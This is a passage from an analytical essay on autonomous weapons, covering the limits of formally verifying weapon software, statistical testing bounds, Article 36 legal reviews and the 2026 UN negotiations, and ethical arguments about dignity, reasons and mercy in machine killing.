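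They also suggest applying Proposition 10 to the robot itself, to support the suspicion that the moral behaviour of intelligent machines may be hard to predict or verify. Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which covers every question about what a program computes that has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. Melo and colleagues use it to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes how far the theorem reaches. He finds that it cannot in general settle whether one can decide that a machine is moral, intelligent or safely contained, so deciding such things may be possible.

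Whoever is right about Rice's theorem, these results concern testing an arbitrary machine, whereas an army has a particular machine and usually had some say in how its engineers built it. The theorems do rule out a tool that can check any software for sabotage and always reach the correct answer, so a ministry should not believe a contractor who offers one.

### When the inputs are finite

Real machines accept only inputs of finite length. If the switch software reads exactly 64 bits, the question is decidable, because an inspector can try all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs and see whether any of them sends a train at the workers. The construction in the proof also stops working, because A could simulate at most 64 steps of B, which would reveal almost nothing about whether B ever halts.

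Finiteness is less of a relief than it sounds, because each extra bit doubles the work.

| Length of input | Number of possible inputs | Time at a billion inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A single frame from a weapon's camera contains far more than 80 bits, and software with a memory may respond to a whole series of frames. Melo and colleagues likewise observe that an inspector could in principle check every input to a neural network with inputs of fixed size, but not in practice. They suggest that the inspector could instead divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, and check the regions.

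In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that undecidability remains an obstacle even when systems are finite. He accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, although the computation is impractically large in the worst case. But he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that certifying a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable.

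An army about to launch a weapon needs a certificate only for that weapon. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that rewrites its own software keeps turning into a different system, and he proves that no general method can tell in advance whether the next change will preserve safety. This is a problem for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. However, his proof covers only update methods that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It does not apply if engineers freeze the software before launch, or if the weapon installs only updates already proved safe.

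The size of the search is also a problem in moral reasoning generally. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. If the taste of each ingredient depends on the others, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion, which would take about 34 years at one a second. Planning strikes can have the same structure, since destroying one bridge may make it pointless, or far more harmful, to destroy another. A computer that assessed a billion combinations a second would need about a second for 30 possible strikes, but some 37 years for 60.

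Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers must accept results that are good enough for the time and computing power available. Human staff officers have the same problem and don't consider every combination of 60 strikes either.

### Software that comes with a proof

Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require producers of intelligent machines to supply the software, a specification of what it must do, and a computer-checkable proof that it meets the specification. An inspector then does not have to work out from scratch whether the program is safe. Software supplied with such a proof is called proof-carrying code.

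Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker tests the steps in order and always finishes. Coq and Isabelle, two of the tools named in the paper, check proofs this way.

Suppose the last instruction in the switch software sends the train to the siding if the requested track is closed, and otherwise sends it to the requested track. The specification is that no train enters a closed track, and the railway guarantees that the siding is always open. The proof needs two cases. If the requested track is closed, the train goes to the siding, which is open. If the requested track is open, the train goes there. Those two cases cover every possible input, so there is no need to spend 585 years testing each one.

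The engineer's program could be safe even if she has no proof. If every safe program had a proof, an inspector could decide whether any program is safe by searching for a proof and for a dangerous input at the same time, since one of the searches would eventually succeed. Proposition 10 shows that no such procedure exists, so for any trustworthy checker, some safe programs have no proof it can accept. The railway has to reject those programs, but this is a small loss because it needs only one safe program for its switch and can ask the engineer to write a simpler one. It can also let her go home in the meantime. The robot in the thought experiment may only install her software or detain her, which is part of the reason it faces a dilemma.

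Melo and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They propose building systems from components that engineers have already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Engineers could build an unlimited number of safe systems this way, even though no one can sort all existing systems into safe and unsafe. Another of their designs filters the output, much as the ethical governor does, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining the standard that the output must meet.

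That difficulty is severe for weapons. A producer might prove that the software never issues a release command while the navigation system gives a position outside a set boundary. The producer could not prove that the weapon never kills a civilian, only that it never fires at anyone its classifier has labelled a civilian. Such a proof, like the ethical governor, gives no protection against a wrong label or a position that jamming has falsified.

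Proofs would not help the drones that inspect convoys either. People who have sabotaged an autopilot cannot attach a valid proof that it is safe, but the owner of an old and harmless car may not have one either, so a missing proof does not justify killing the passengers. Requiring a proof is useful to someone who can refuse a product, such as an army buying weapons. Even then, Englert and colleagues do not propose the requirement as a way to make autonomous weapons acceptable, since they think the best choice is never to develop them.

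### Human inspectors and the legal standard

In one version of the fourth trolley case, a person checks the engineer's code by hand. The paper deliberately leaves open whether that person would do better than the robot, so its result is not a comparison between machines and soldiers. Fox gives a reason to doubt that people would have an advantage. He defends the thesis that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine could not compute given enough time. If that is true and human thinking is a physical process, the theorem applies to a human inspector too.

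Someone who rejects the thesis could hold that human insight is not computation. But the advantage this gave humans would be in judging programs like the Fermat search, and very few targeting decisions depend on what a program would do on every possible input. The commander in the valley needs to know whether the radar is still working and whether a bus has stopped beside it. As with the rusted switch, the commander lacks information, and a better camera may supply it.

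*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) lists obstacles that come up much more often when a machine has to follow the law of war. The rules are of many kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. These problems are hard for engineers, but no theorem shows that software can't get better at them.

Humanitarian law also sets a lower standard than Englert and colleagues, who count an inspector as a failure if it misses a single case out of infinitely many. The law requires only the judgement of a reasonable commander. An army that examined an autopilot with good tools and found nothing would not be guilty of an unlawful decision if the software later proved to have a trigger that nobody could reasonably have found. Because the law presumes civilian status in case of doubt, a drone that holds fire until it has found a trigger is closer to what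 the law requires than one that attacks whenever it cannot establish that a program is safe.

### A drone that never makes up its mind

Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to a machine's own moral reasoning. He argues that machines that infer moral principles from examples, instead of receiving them as coded rules, cannot be moral agents. He recasts moral problems as "algorithmic moral questions", which a program could in principle work through step by step. But no general method can determine whether a program working on such a question will ever finish. In his example, a military drone ordered to strike a target encounters human shields. It begins to reconsider, never reaches a new decision, and so carries out the strike.

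Turing proved that no method can tell for every program whether it halts, but engineers can still write programs that always do. The halting problem therefore does not imply that a drone's reasoning would go on forever. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each image before producing its output, and more elaborate reasoning can have a deadline. Melo and colleagues describe a counter that forces a system to stop after a set number of steps. They note that language models already work this way, since their operators cut off the output at a fixed length if the model has not ended it. They also warn that a system that always halts can still run forever if another program keeps calling it in a loop, so the deadline has to cover the whole decision.

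With a two-second deadline, Passamonti's drone would always stop deliberating within two seconds. Its action would then depend on the instruction that applies when time runs out. His drone strikes because the original order remains in force until something replaces it. If its designers had made it abort the attack whenever its reasoning was incomplete, the drone would have spared the human shields even though it never finished deliberating.

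Melo and colleagues also suggest a more gradual deadline, in which the system's score falls over time until continuing is never worthwhile. For a weapon, this could be dangerous, because training on such a score would reward haste. If destroying a target earns 10 points and each second of reasoning subtracts one, a drone that strikes after one second scores 9, and one that takes six seconds to check for civilians scores 4. A simple counter that aborts the attack when time runs out does not have this effect.

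Passamonti could reply that a machine which aborts because its time is up has not understood anything about human shields and is not reasoning morally. That may well be true, and it supports his claim that the machine is not a moral agent. But people also run out of time to think and are still considered moral agents, so the deadline alone can't disqualify the machine. Its lack of understanding might, but the halting problem provides no evidence about understanding.

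### An excuse for war crimes

Englert and colleagues worried that governments might misuse their theorem. They predicted that some users of autonomous weapons would want machines that test the limits of the law without consequences for anyone. After an atrocity, a government could blame a malfunction and call it "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". Englert and colleagues suggested that regulators require every autonomous robot to have a registered legal custodian.

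The excuse also rests on a mathematical mistake. Suppose an inspecting drone destroys a convoy whose software was harmless. The theorem guarantees that every inspector fails on some program, but this failure was still avoidable, because some other inspector would have classified this program correctly. The drone also did not have to shoot when its inspection was inconclusive. Its designers could have made it hold fire until it found a trigger, and it would then have spared this convoy.

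## What testing and legal review can establish

An army can test a weapon to estimate how often it will go wrong, which a theorem about computability cannot show. Most armies also have a legal duty to examine a new weapon before using it. In the valley, the munition with a camera should hold fire while an unexpected vehicle is within 50 metres of the radar. Before a commander relies on that rule, somebody has to find out how often the munition fires anyway.

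### Who has to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would violate international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a government that buys a munition abroad has to review it too. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but not the United States, Israel or Türkiye, where companies designed the Hornet, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 respectively.

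Whether a state is a party to the protocol is a poor guide to whether it reviews its weapons. The United States, which is not a party, has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since the 1970s. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the experts' final week of talks in September 2026, Ukraine said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. It called weapons review an emerging standard of international law. Türkiye disagreed shortly before the group adopted its report, saying that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the text did not reflect settled customary law.

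Article 36 doesn't oblige a state to publish a review or even announce that it held one. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. The United Kingdom saw this as the most valuable part of the provision because it could build international confidence. But outsiders would not learn from shared procedures whether a particular weapon passed its review, or on what evidence.

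### What the reviewer needs to know

A lawyer reviewing a new rifle bullet checks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific target. A firing range can supply most of the technical facts, since the bullet flies in much the same way over a barracks as over a market. An autonomous weapon may behave quite differently in those two places, because its choice of target depends on what its sensors detect. Its reviewer therefore has to ask about the surroundings as well:

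1. What triggers a strike, and what else in the places where the army expects to use the weapon could produce the same sensor readings?
2. In which terrain and weather, and against which kinds of deception, did engineers test it, and how often did it fail in each?
3. Which limits on area, time and number of strikes would still work if recognition failed?
4. What will the crew know at launch, and can they stop an attack afterwards?
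5. Which changes to the software or to its use would make these answers out of date?

Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. The valley munition might be acceptable at sea and in uninhabited areas but not beside a public road. Such a condition protects nobody unless the people using the weapon know about it. The United Kingdom wanted guidance and training to reach the whole chain of command, especially the people operating the weapon.

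### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose engineers repeatedly park a vehicle beside a dummy radar and send the munition over it. A trial is a failure if the munition commits to an attack. If the chance of failure is p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

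(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A munition with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
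| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 82 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the engineers would then need some 47,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If each trial used up a $50,000 munition, 30,000 trials would cost $1.5 billion. Engineers can save most of this by flying the sensors and software on a reusable drone, or by running the trials in simulation. A simulated trial is good evidence only if the software responds to the artificial scene as it would to a real one.

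The trials also have to be independent. Thirty flights may produce 30,000 frames of video, but if the software gets every frame of a flight right or every frame wrong, the engineers have only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is about 10% rather than 1 in 10,000.

A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in a special case. Suppose one vehicle in 500 is a white ambulance standing in snow. If the 30,000 trials match real traffic, about 60 of them will include such an ambulance. Sixty trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the failure rate for these ambulances. The munition could attack one in 20 of them and still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can test for this by running many more trials with ambulances in snow, but only if someone thinks of that case.

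Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by giving the weapon separate safeguards. If a camera and a heat sensor each miss one vehicle in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. About 300 trials of each sensor without a miss could support that estimate, instead of 30,000 trials of the pair. Engineers would also have to test whether the misses are independent, since one scene may fool both sensors. A formal proof can cover every input without trials, but only for properties that engineers can specify exactly.

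All these bounds apply only where use resembles the trials, which is why diplomats debated the wording of a paragraph about testing in September. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected in a joint statement that the latest draft had dropped the word "variable" before "environments". They feared that a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings unlike those where it would use the weapon. Mexico and Ukraine wanted realistic simulations, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only when necessary, since other methods may establish a weapon's performance. The British position is reasonable for a sensor's range or a warhead's blast, but whether it is reasonable for recognition depends on whether the other methods cover as many scenes as simulations would.

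### What changes after the trials

Random trials measure how a weapon performs in ordinary conditions, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which it performs worst. Suppose one scene in 100,000 would fool the munition. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 random trials would miss it. An enemy who discovered the scene could reproduce it every day, perhaps with some paint and a tarpaulin, and raise the failure rate at that place to nearly 100%. An army can hire people to look for such weaknesses before the enemy does. This is well worth doing, but it produces only a list of the weaknesses they found, with no equivalent of the 3/n bound for those they missed.

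After a software update, an army is no longer using the version that passed the trials. The old results remain useful only to the extent that the update left the weapon's behaviour unchanged. This is hard to predict for a neural network, since retraining it to recognise a new type of truck can also change how it distinguishes trucks from buses. An army that updated the weapon's software every week and repeated 30,000 trials each time would have to run almost 4,300 a day, which it could do in simulation but not with real vehicles.

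States disagree about which updates need a new legal review. The December draft called for a review after changes with a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's expected effects. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair later replaced "substantially" with "material", which the United Kingdom had recommended as the more familiar term in legal reviews. Some delegations opposed a separate provision on modified weapons, while Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. Under either wording, engineers may not know whether an update meets the threshold until they have tested it. A sensible army would repeat at least a standard set of trials after every update and send the results to the lawyers if anything changed.

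If a weapon learns in the field, engineers have no fixed version to test. Two munitions that leave the factory with the same software may behave differently after a month on different parts of the front. The December draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This clearly covers a munition that extends its own search area, but less clearly one that keeps to its area and target list while gradually changing what it recognises as a radar truck.

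The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when a learning system should trigger a review. The simplest solution is to let the weapon collect data in the field and have engineers retrain the system on that data at a base, where they can test the new version before installing it.

Trials of one machine also reveal little about how a group of machines will behave. A group of 100 munitions contains 4,950 pairs, not counting larger combinations. Suppose each munition treats a report from another as confirmation of a target. One munition mistakes a tractor for a radar truck and reports it, a second repeats the report, and the first counts the repetition as independent evidence. They could then attack a tractor that neither would have attacked alone. Engineers can find this fault by testing the munitions together, but they can't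 test them with the enemy's machines because they don't have the enemy's software.

Because every copy of the software has the same weaknesses, an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may come from dozens of munitions making the same mistake on one foggy morning rather than from isolated errors spread over years.

### Predictability and explanation

People often call a weapon unpredictable without saying whether they mean its behaviour or its effects. A simple landmine behaves predictably, because it explodes when somebody steps on it, but its effects are unpredictable because nobody knows who that will be. For a neural network that chooses among warships on an otherwise empty sea, the behaviour is harder to predict than the effects. Its makers may be unable to predict which ship it will attack, but they can be fairly confident that it will hit a warship.

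A decision is explainable if people can find out the reasons for it, but it may still be unpredictable. After the munition hits the bus, its records may show exactly how the camera failed to separate the bus from the trees behind it, although nobody foresaw that failure. Predictability doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Thousands of trials may show that a network reliably recognises a type of radar without revealing which features it uses.

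Reliability means the weapon consistently does what its designers intended, but this could still be unlawful if they chose a bad target profile. Traceability, as the United Kingdom explained it, generally means being able to reconstruct the data and steps behind a system's output.

Predictable effects matter most to a commander about to launch. Utrecht University and its partner argued that humanitarian law does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but that assessing proportionality and taking precautions both require some ability to foresee an attack's effects. Explanations are more useful to engineers and investigators, though they can also help a reviewer. For example, a reviewer who learns that a network recognises radar trucks by the snow chains on their wheels will know not to rely on its winter test results for summer use.

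### A ban on effects nobody can anticipate

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and in 2021 it recommended that the ban cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate and limit what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a military objective or judge the likely harm to civilians. The law already prohibits such indiscriminate use, but an explicit ban would give commanders and reviewers a definite question to answer.

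The December 2025 draft was narrower. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It did not mention explanations, and it restricted how armies use a weapon without banning the weapon itself, so the same munition could be allowed at sea but prohibited in a town. The reference to existing law also weakened the draft, because a state that believes the law already tolerates a lot of uncertainty could read the new rule the same way.

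By July 2026, the draft report contained this prohibition and a separate paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep both, arguing that together they put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance. The United Arab Emirates and others had asked how predictable a weapon must be. Singapore noted this question and joined France and Australia in wanting "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. The United Kingdom said the terms are technical and have no distinct legal meaning.

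The version that the group adopted omitted all four terms, along with references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. A more general requirement survived. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the agreed measures as resting on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

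The prohibition itself probably survived too. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. According to the United Nations transcript, shortly before adoption Türkiye still cited paragraph 32, the prohibition's number in the July draft, as one of the formulations it would read as restating existing obligations. This is not conclusive, because other paragraphs changed number during the week. The report is not binding, and in November the review conference extended the work to 2028 without committing states to binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

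Deleting the four words may matter less than it seems. Two days before the adoption, Utrecht University and its partner argued that other paragraphs already contained most of what the words meant. The prohibition dealt with predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data with reliability, and the requirement of understanding with explainability. Traceability was the least covered, so they proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. On this view, the deletion makes it harder to investigate a bad strike but has less effect on a commander's decision whether to launch.

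### Bounding the harm

Armed forces can reply that they do not need to predict or explain each decision if they limit what the weapon can do. The December draft listed such limits: the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. Suppose a commander releases four munitions, each able to strike once, and no blast in the permitted area could reach more than two civilians. Even if all four munitions strike the wrong targets, they can harm at most 4 × 2 = 8 civilians. The commander knows this without understanding the network that selects the targets.

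This reply works well on the open sea, where there may be no civilians within reach of a blast. A time limit also makes testing easier, since a timer that disarms the warhead after 20 minutes is much simpler than a neural network, and engineers can build it as a separate device.

On land, the bound depends on how many people each vehicle carries, which neither the engineers nor the reviewer controls. If buses with 30 passengers use the road, four munitions with the same software and limits could harm 120 people. A low bound does not make a strike lawful, because a munition that can kill at most two people may still kill two farmers whom nobody had any reason to attack.

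Unlike a boundary or a timer, a limit on target types works only if the weapon recognises its targets correctly. If a munition mistakes a bus for a radar, an instruction to attack only radars will not stop it, but a boundary or a timer can still restrict where or for how long it can attack. A weapon whose software its reviewer cannot understand therefore needs at least one limit that does not depend on that software.

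### Testing at the speed of procurement

Armies are trying to buy this software much faster than they buy aircraft. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that the F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Some states now buy software in repeated small steps, work more closely with suppliers and try out new ways of checking that a product is lawful, safe and reliable.

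Buying quickly doesn't always conflict with testing, because an army that buys in small steps can test at every step and reject a bad product early. But Goussac and Boulanin, who interviewed officials and held a closed workshop, found it difficult to establish how states are carrying out their commitments to responsible military AI during faster purchases. They also report a shortage of skilled staff and say that hype can obscure what a product can do.

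One reason for armies to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently is that a supplier can choose which results to report. A munition that fails on average once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A supplier that ran 20 batches of 300 trials would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and could truthfully advertise that batch as 300 trials without a failure. A buyer can prevent this by demanding the results of every batch or by running the trials itself.

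Written US policy is fairly demanding. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and further testing after changes to a system, but it does not set a maximum failure rate. The Pentagon has less capacity to check compliance because a May 2025 memorandum by Pete Hegseth, then Secretary of Defense, cut its operational testing office to about 45 people, roughly half its previous staff.

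Lawyers are also still developing their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting that Australia has convened on the subject with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. A published error rate would also help show how much testing is enough. If a contract allowed one failure in 1,000 and required 95% confidence, a supplier reporting 500 trials without a failure would have run about a sixth of the failure-free trials it needed.

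## Whether killing by machine is wrong even when the machine is accurate

Suppose an army tests an autonomous weapon thoroughly and finds that five in every 1,000 of its attacks break the law of war, compared with 20 for the best human force. In one of its lawful attacks, the weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier filling water bottles at a river and kills him. No civilians are nearby and he is not surrendering, so a human sniper could lawfully have shot him too.

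In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council (A/HRC/23/47), Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if they save lives on average. If it is, he held, no level of technical skill can justify using them. Critics of the weapons have mainly argued that it is wrong because it violates the victim's dignity, because a machine has no reasons for killing, or because a machine shows no mercy.

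### Considering the person

Heyns and the American philosopher Peter Asaro both make the argument from dignity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is permissible only if a person has considered whether that killing is justified.
2. A machine cannot do this considering, because it does not understand what a human life is worth.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person considers that particular killing.
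4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if a person who had considered it would have done the same.

Heyns thinks somebody has to deliberate and take on the moral burden of each life lost. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that the law itself requires this deliberation. He compares targeting with a trial. He would not accept a computer in place of a judge, however well it performed, because due process includes the right to question a rule and appeal to human understanding. He thinks the rules of distinction and proportionality likewise oblige an attacker to deliberate as well as reach an acceptable answer.

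The comparison is imperfect, because a human sniper would not give the soldier at the river a hearing either, and would at most think about him for a moment.

If a machine made better judgements than people, Asaro would have it advise them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attacks are unlawful when soldiers decide alone, eight when the machine advises them, and five when the machine acts alone. Asaro would accept the three additional unlawful attacks that result from keeping people in charge, since he wants human review even of a process that is "measurably better than human performance". A defender of the weapons would ask what the victims of those three attacks gained from human control.

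### Shells, mines and corpses

Gunners shell a trench without knowing who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. In *Robots and Respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow adds the example of an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, probably without knowing whom it will kill. If her attack is compatible with respect for those people, it is hard to see why a commander could not launch an autonomous weapon with the same respect.

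Supporters of the dignity argument could condemn the older weapons too. This is plausible for mines, which Heyns says were banned partly because of similar concerns, but few people want to ban artillery. Supporters could instead relax the first premise to require only that someone consider a group of people at a particular place and time, as the gunners do. A commander who sends an autonomous munition to attack the troops at one river crossing over the next ten minutes also meets that requirement. The argument would then count only against weapons that search widely or for a long time.

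Another reply is that the soldier loses his life whether a machine or a person kills him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why the difference should matter morally. Their own explanation is that soldiers have an unspoken contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings. A commander who sends a machine breaks the contract. This would explain why the objection does not depend on how much the victim suffers. But it is doubtful that soldiers, especially conscripts, have agreed to anything so specific.

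Sparrow answers that people widely regard mutilating a dead enemy as a war crime, though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses disrespect for his humanity. A way of killing could be wrong for the same reason, even if it hurts no more than another. Convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, and Sparrow takes public revulsion at killer robots as evidence that present conventions condemn them. But people who grew up with these weapons might find them no more disrespectful than cruise missiles, and he concedes that this dependence on convention makes the case against them much weaker than critics might prefer.

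In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviews this debate and concludes that the weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

Defenders also point out that people often kill without considering anything. A frightened sentry may fire at a shape, and a bored sniper may shoot the soldier at the river while thinking about something else. Asaro replies that human failures are no reason to lower the standard, which he also applies to people. Someone who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen without time to think "may be no better than an automaton", and he considers it unethical to design such a system. His position is consistent, but an army choosing between tired soldiers and an accurate machine may not have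 his ideal decision-maker. His standard gives that army a reason to provide its soldiers with more time and better training, but it doesn't show that the soldiers are preferable as they are.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser accept that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as people do, but they object that it still could not act for the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* calls this argument well known and disputes it.

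One argument against autonomous weapons is that acting rightly requires doing what a good person would do and doing it for the right reason, for instance because the target is a combatant whose death will help to stop an unjust attack. To act for a reason, someone has to regard a fact as counting in favour of the action. Software can respond to the fact that a man is a combatant, but on this view it does not regard that fact as counting for or against anything. So a machine never kills for the right reason, even if it attacks exactly the people a conscientious soldier would attack.

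They support this with examples of human soldiers. A racist soldier might kill only lawful targets, but do it out of hatred. Most people would object to sending him, even though a better man would have killed the same people. They expect people to be uneasy also about sending a sociopath who feels nothing about killing, and who is therefore closer to the machine.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons. It concludes that machines are morally preferable to ordinary troops because they cannot act for the wrong reasons. Suppose 90 soldiers in 100 fire for good reasons and 10 out of hatred. Replacing them with machines removes 90 good motives and 10 bad ones, so the comparison depends on how much worse it is to kill from hatred than for no reason at all. If it is only slightly worse, the soldiers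 are still morally preferable. The paper also argues that the weapons could preserve human life.

Another possible reply is that only the commander's reasons matter, since a machine, like a bullet, has none of its own. Sparrow accepts that some weapons in development probably have no agency and only carry out the intentions of the people who launch them. But he points out that the more supporters of autonomous weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions by themselves, the harder it is to describe these weapons as mere tools.

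The reply is convincing for the Harpy, because its crew has a reason to destroy any radar in the weapon's library. It is less convincing when the instructions are vague. A commander who orders a machine to attack whatever threatens a bridge has a reason to protect the bridge, but he may have no view about the man with the water bottles.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think their objection is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh. They also accept the odd consequence that a mine that could recognise its victims would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the more advanced mine chooses whom to kill. The advanced mine might still be the better weapon, since it could spare civilians.

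### Sparing a lawful target

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell went out to snipe at the enemy and saw a man run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, and later wrote that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

The man Orwell chose not to shoot was a lawful target, but the law did not require Orwell to shoot him. Soldiers sometimes use that freedom to let an enemy live. Replacing them with machines built to attack every combatant they identify removes this chance of mercy. Heyns warns against replacing people with machines designed to meet the minimum standard for soldiers but unable to exceed it.

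Programmers could make a machine lenient by setting it not to fire at anyone who is unarmed or half dressed, and Arkin's governor could treat this as one more prohibition. This rule might spare more people than soldiers do, since it would apply on every patrol and to every enemy, including those a soldier hated. But Orwell was not following a rule when he held his fire. A programmer has to foresee a case like the man holding up his trousers, and an army has to be willing to buy a weapon that won't fire at some enemy soldiers.

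Soldiers' mercy also has to be weighed against their cruelty. Heyns himself says that robots do not rape and would not torture people unless somebody programmed them to. Suppose soldiers spare five lawful targets for every 1,000 attacks they make, and each attack kills one person. Sending the machine instead means 15 fewer unlawful killings and five more lawful ones. If the only aim is to reduce deaths, sending soldiers is better only if they spare more than 15 people per 1,000 attacks. It is hard to know how often soldiers spare people, because armies rarely record the shots soldiers decide not to fire.

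Soldiers who fight from a distance can still show mercy. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues still matter. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. A drone pilot could notice the same thing through a camera and hold fire.

The mercy argument is more persuasive when the orders are criminal. A government that wants to fire on a demonstration needs many soldiers to obey, and some of them may refuse. Heyns cites the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A machine's good record in earlier wars would not reveal the danger that it would obey criminal orders, because its orders then were lawful.

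### Fifteen fewer unlawful attacks

Heyns and Asaro think no number of lives saved could make killing by machine acceptable. If they are right, an army has to accept 15 more unlawful attacks in every 1,000 rather than let machines kill, and many of the victims will be civilians. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can avoid this result because they think the benefits can outweigh their objection.

Sparrow questions whether a machine's better record is the right kind of benefit to justify using it. An attacker who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the law perfectly because they are able to, even if they seldom do. He is right that a better average excuses nobody. But an army that knows the machine has the better record and sends soldiers anyway is also making a choice, and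 it can foresee that civilians will suffer as a result.

The preferences of the people at risk are relevant to whether killing by machine is wrong, but they do not settle it. Sparrow discusses a claim by the historian Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the civilians were choosing between two threats they had done nothing to bring about. Their preference therefore does not justify the attacks, but it is still good evidence of which threat they found less terrible, and an army that has already decided to attack should take it into account.

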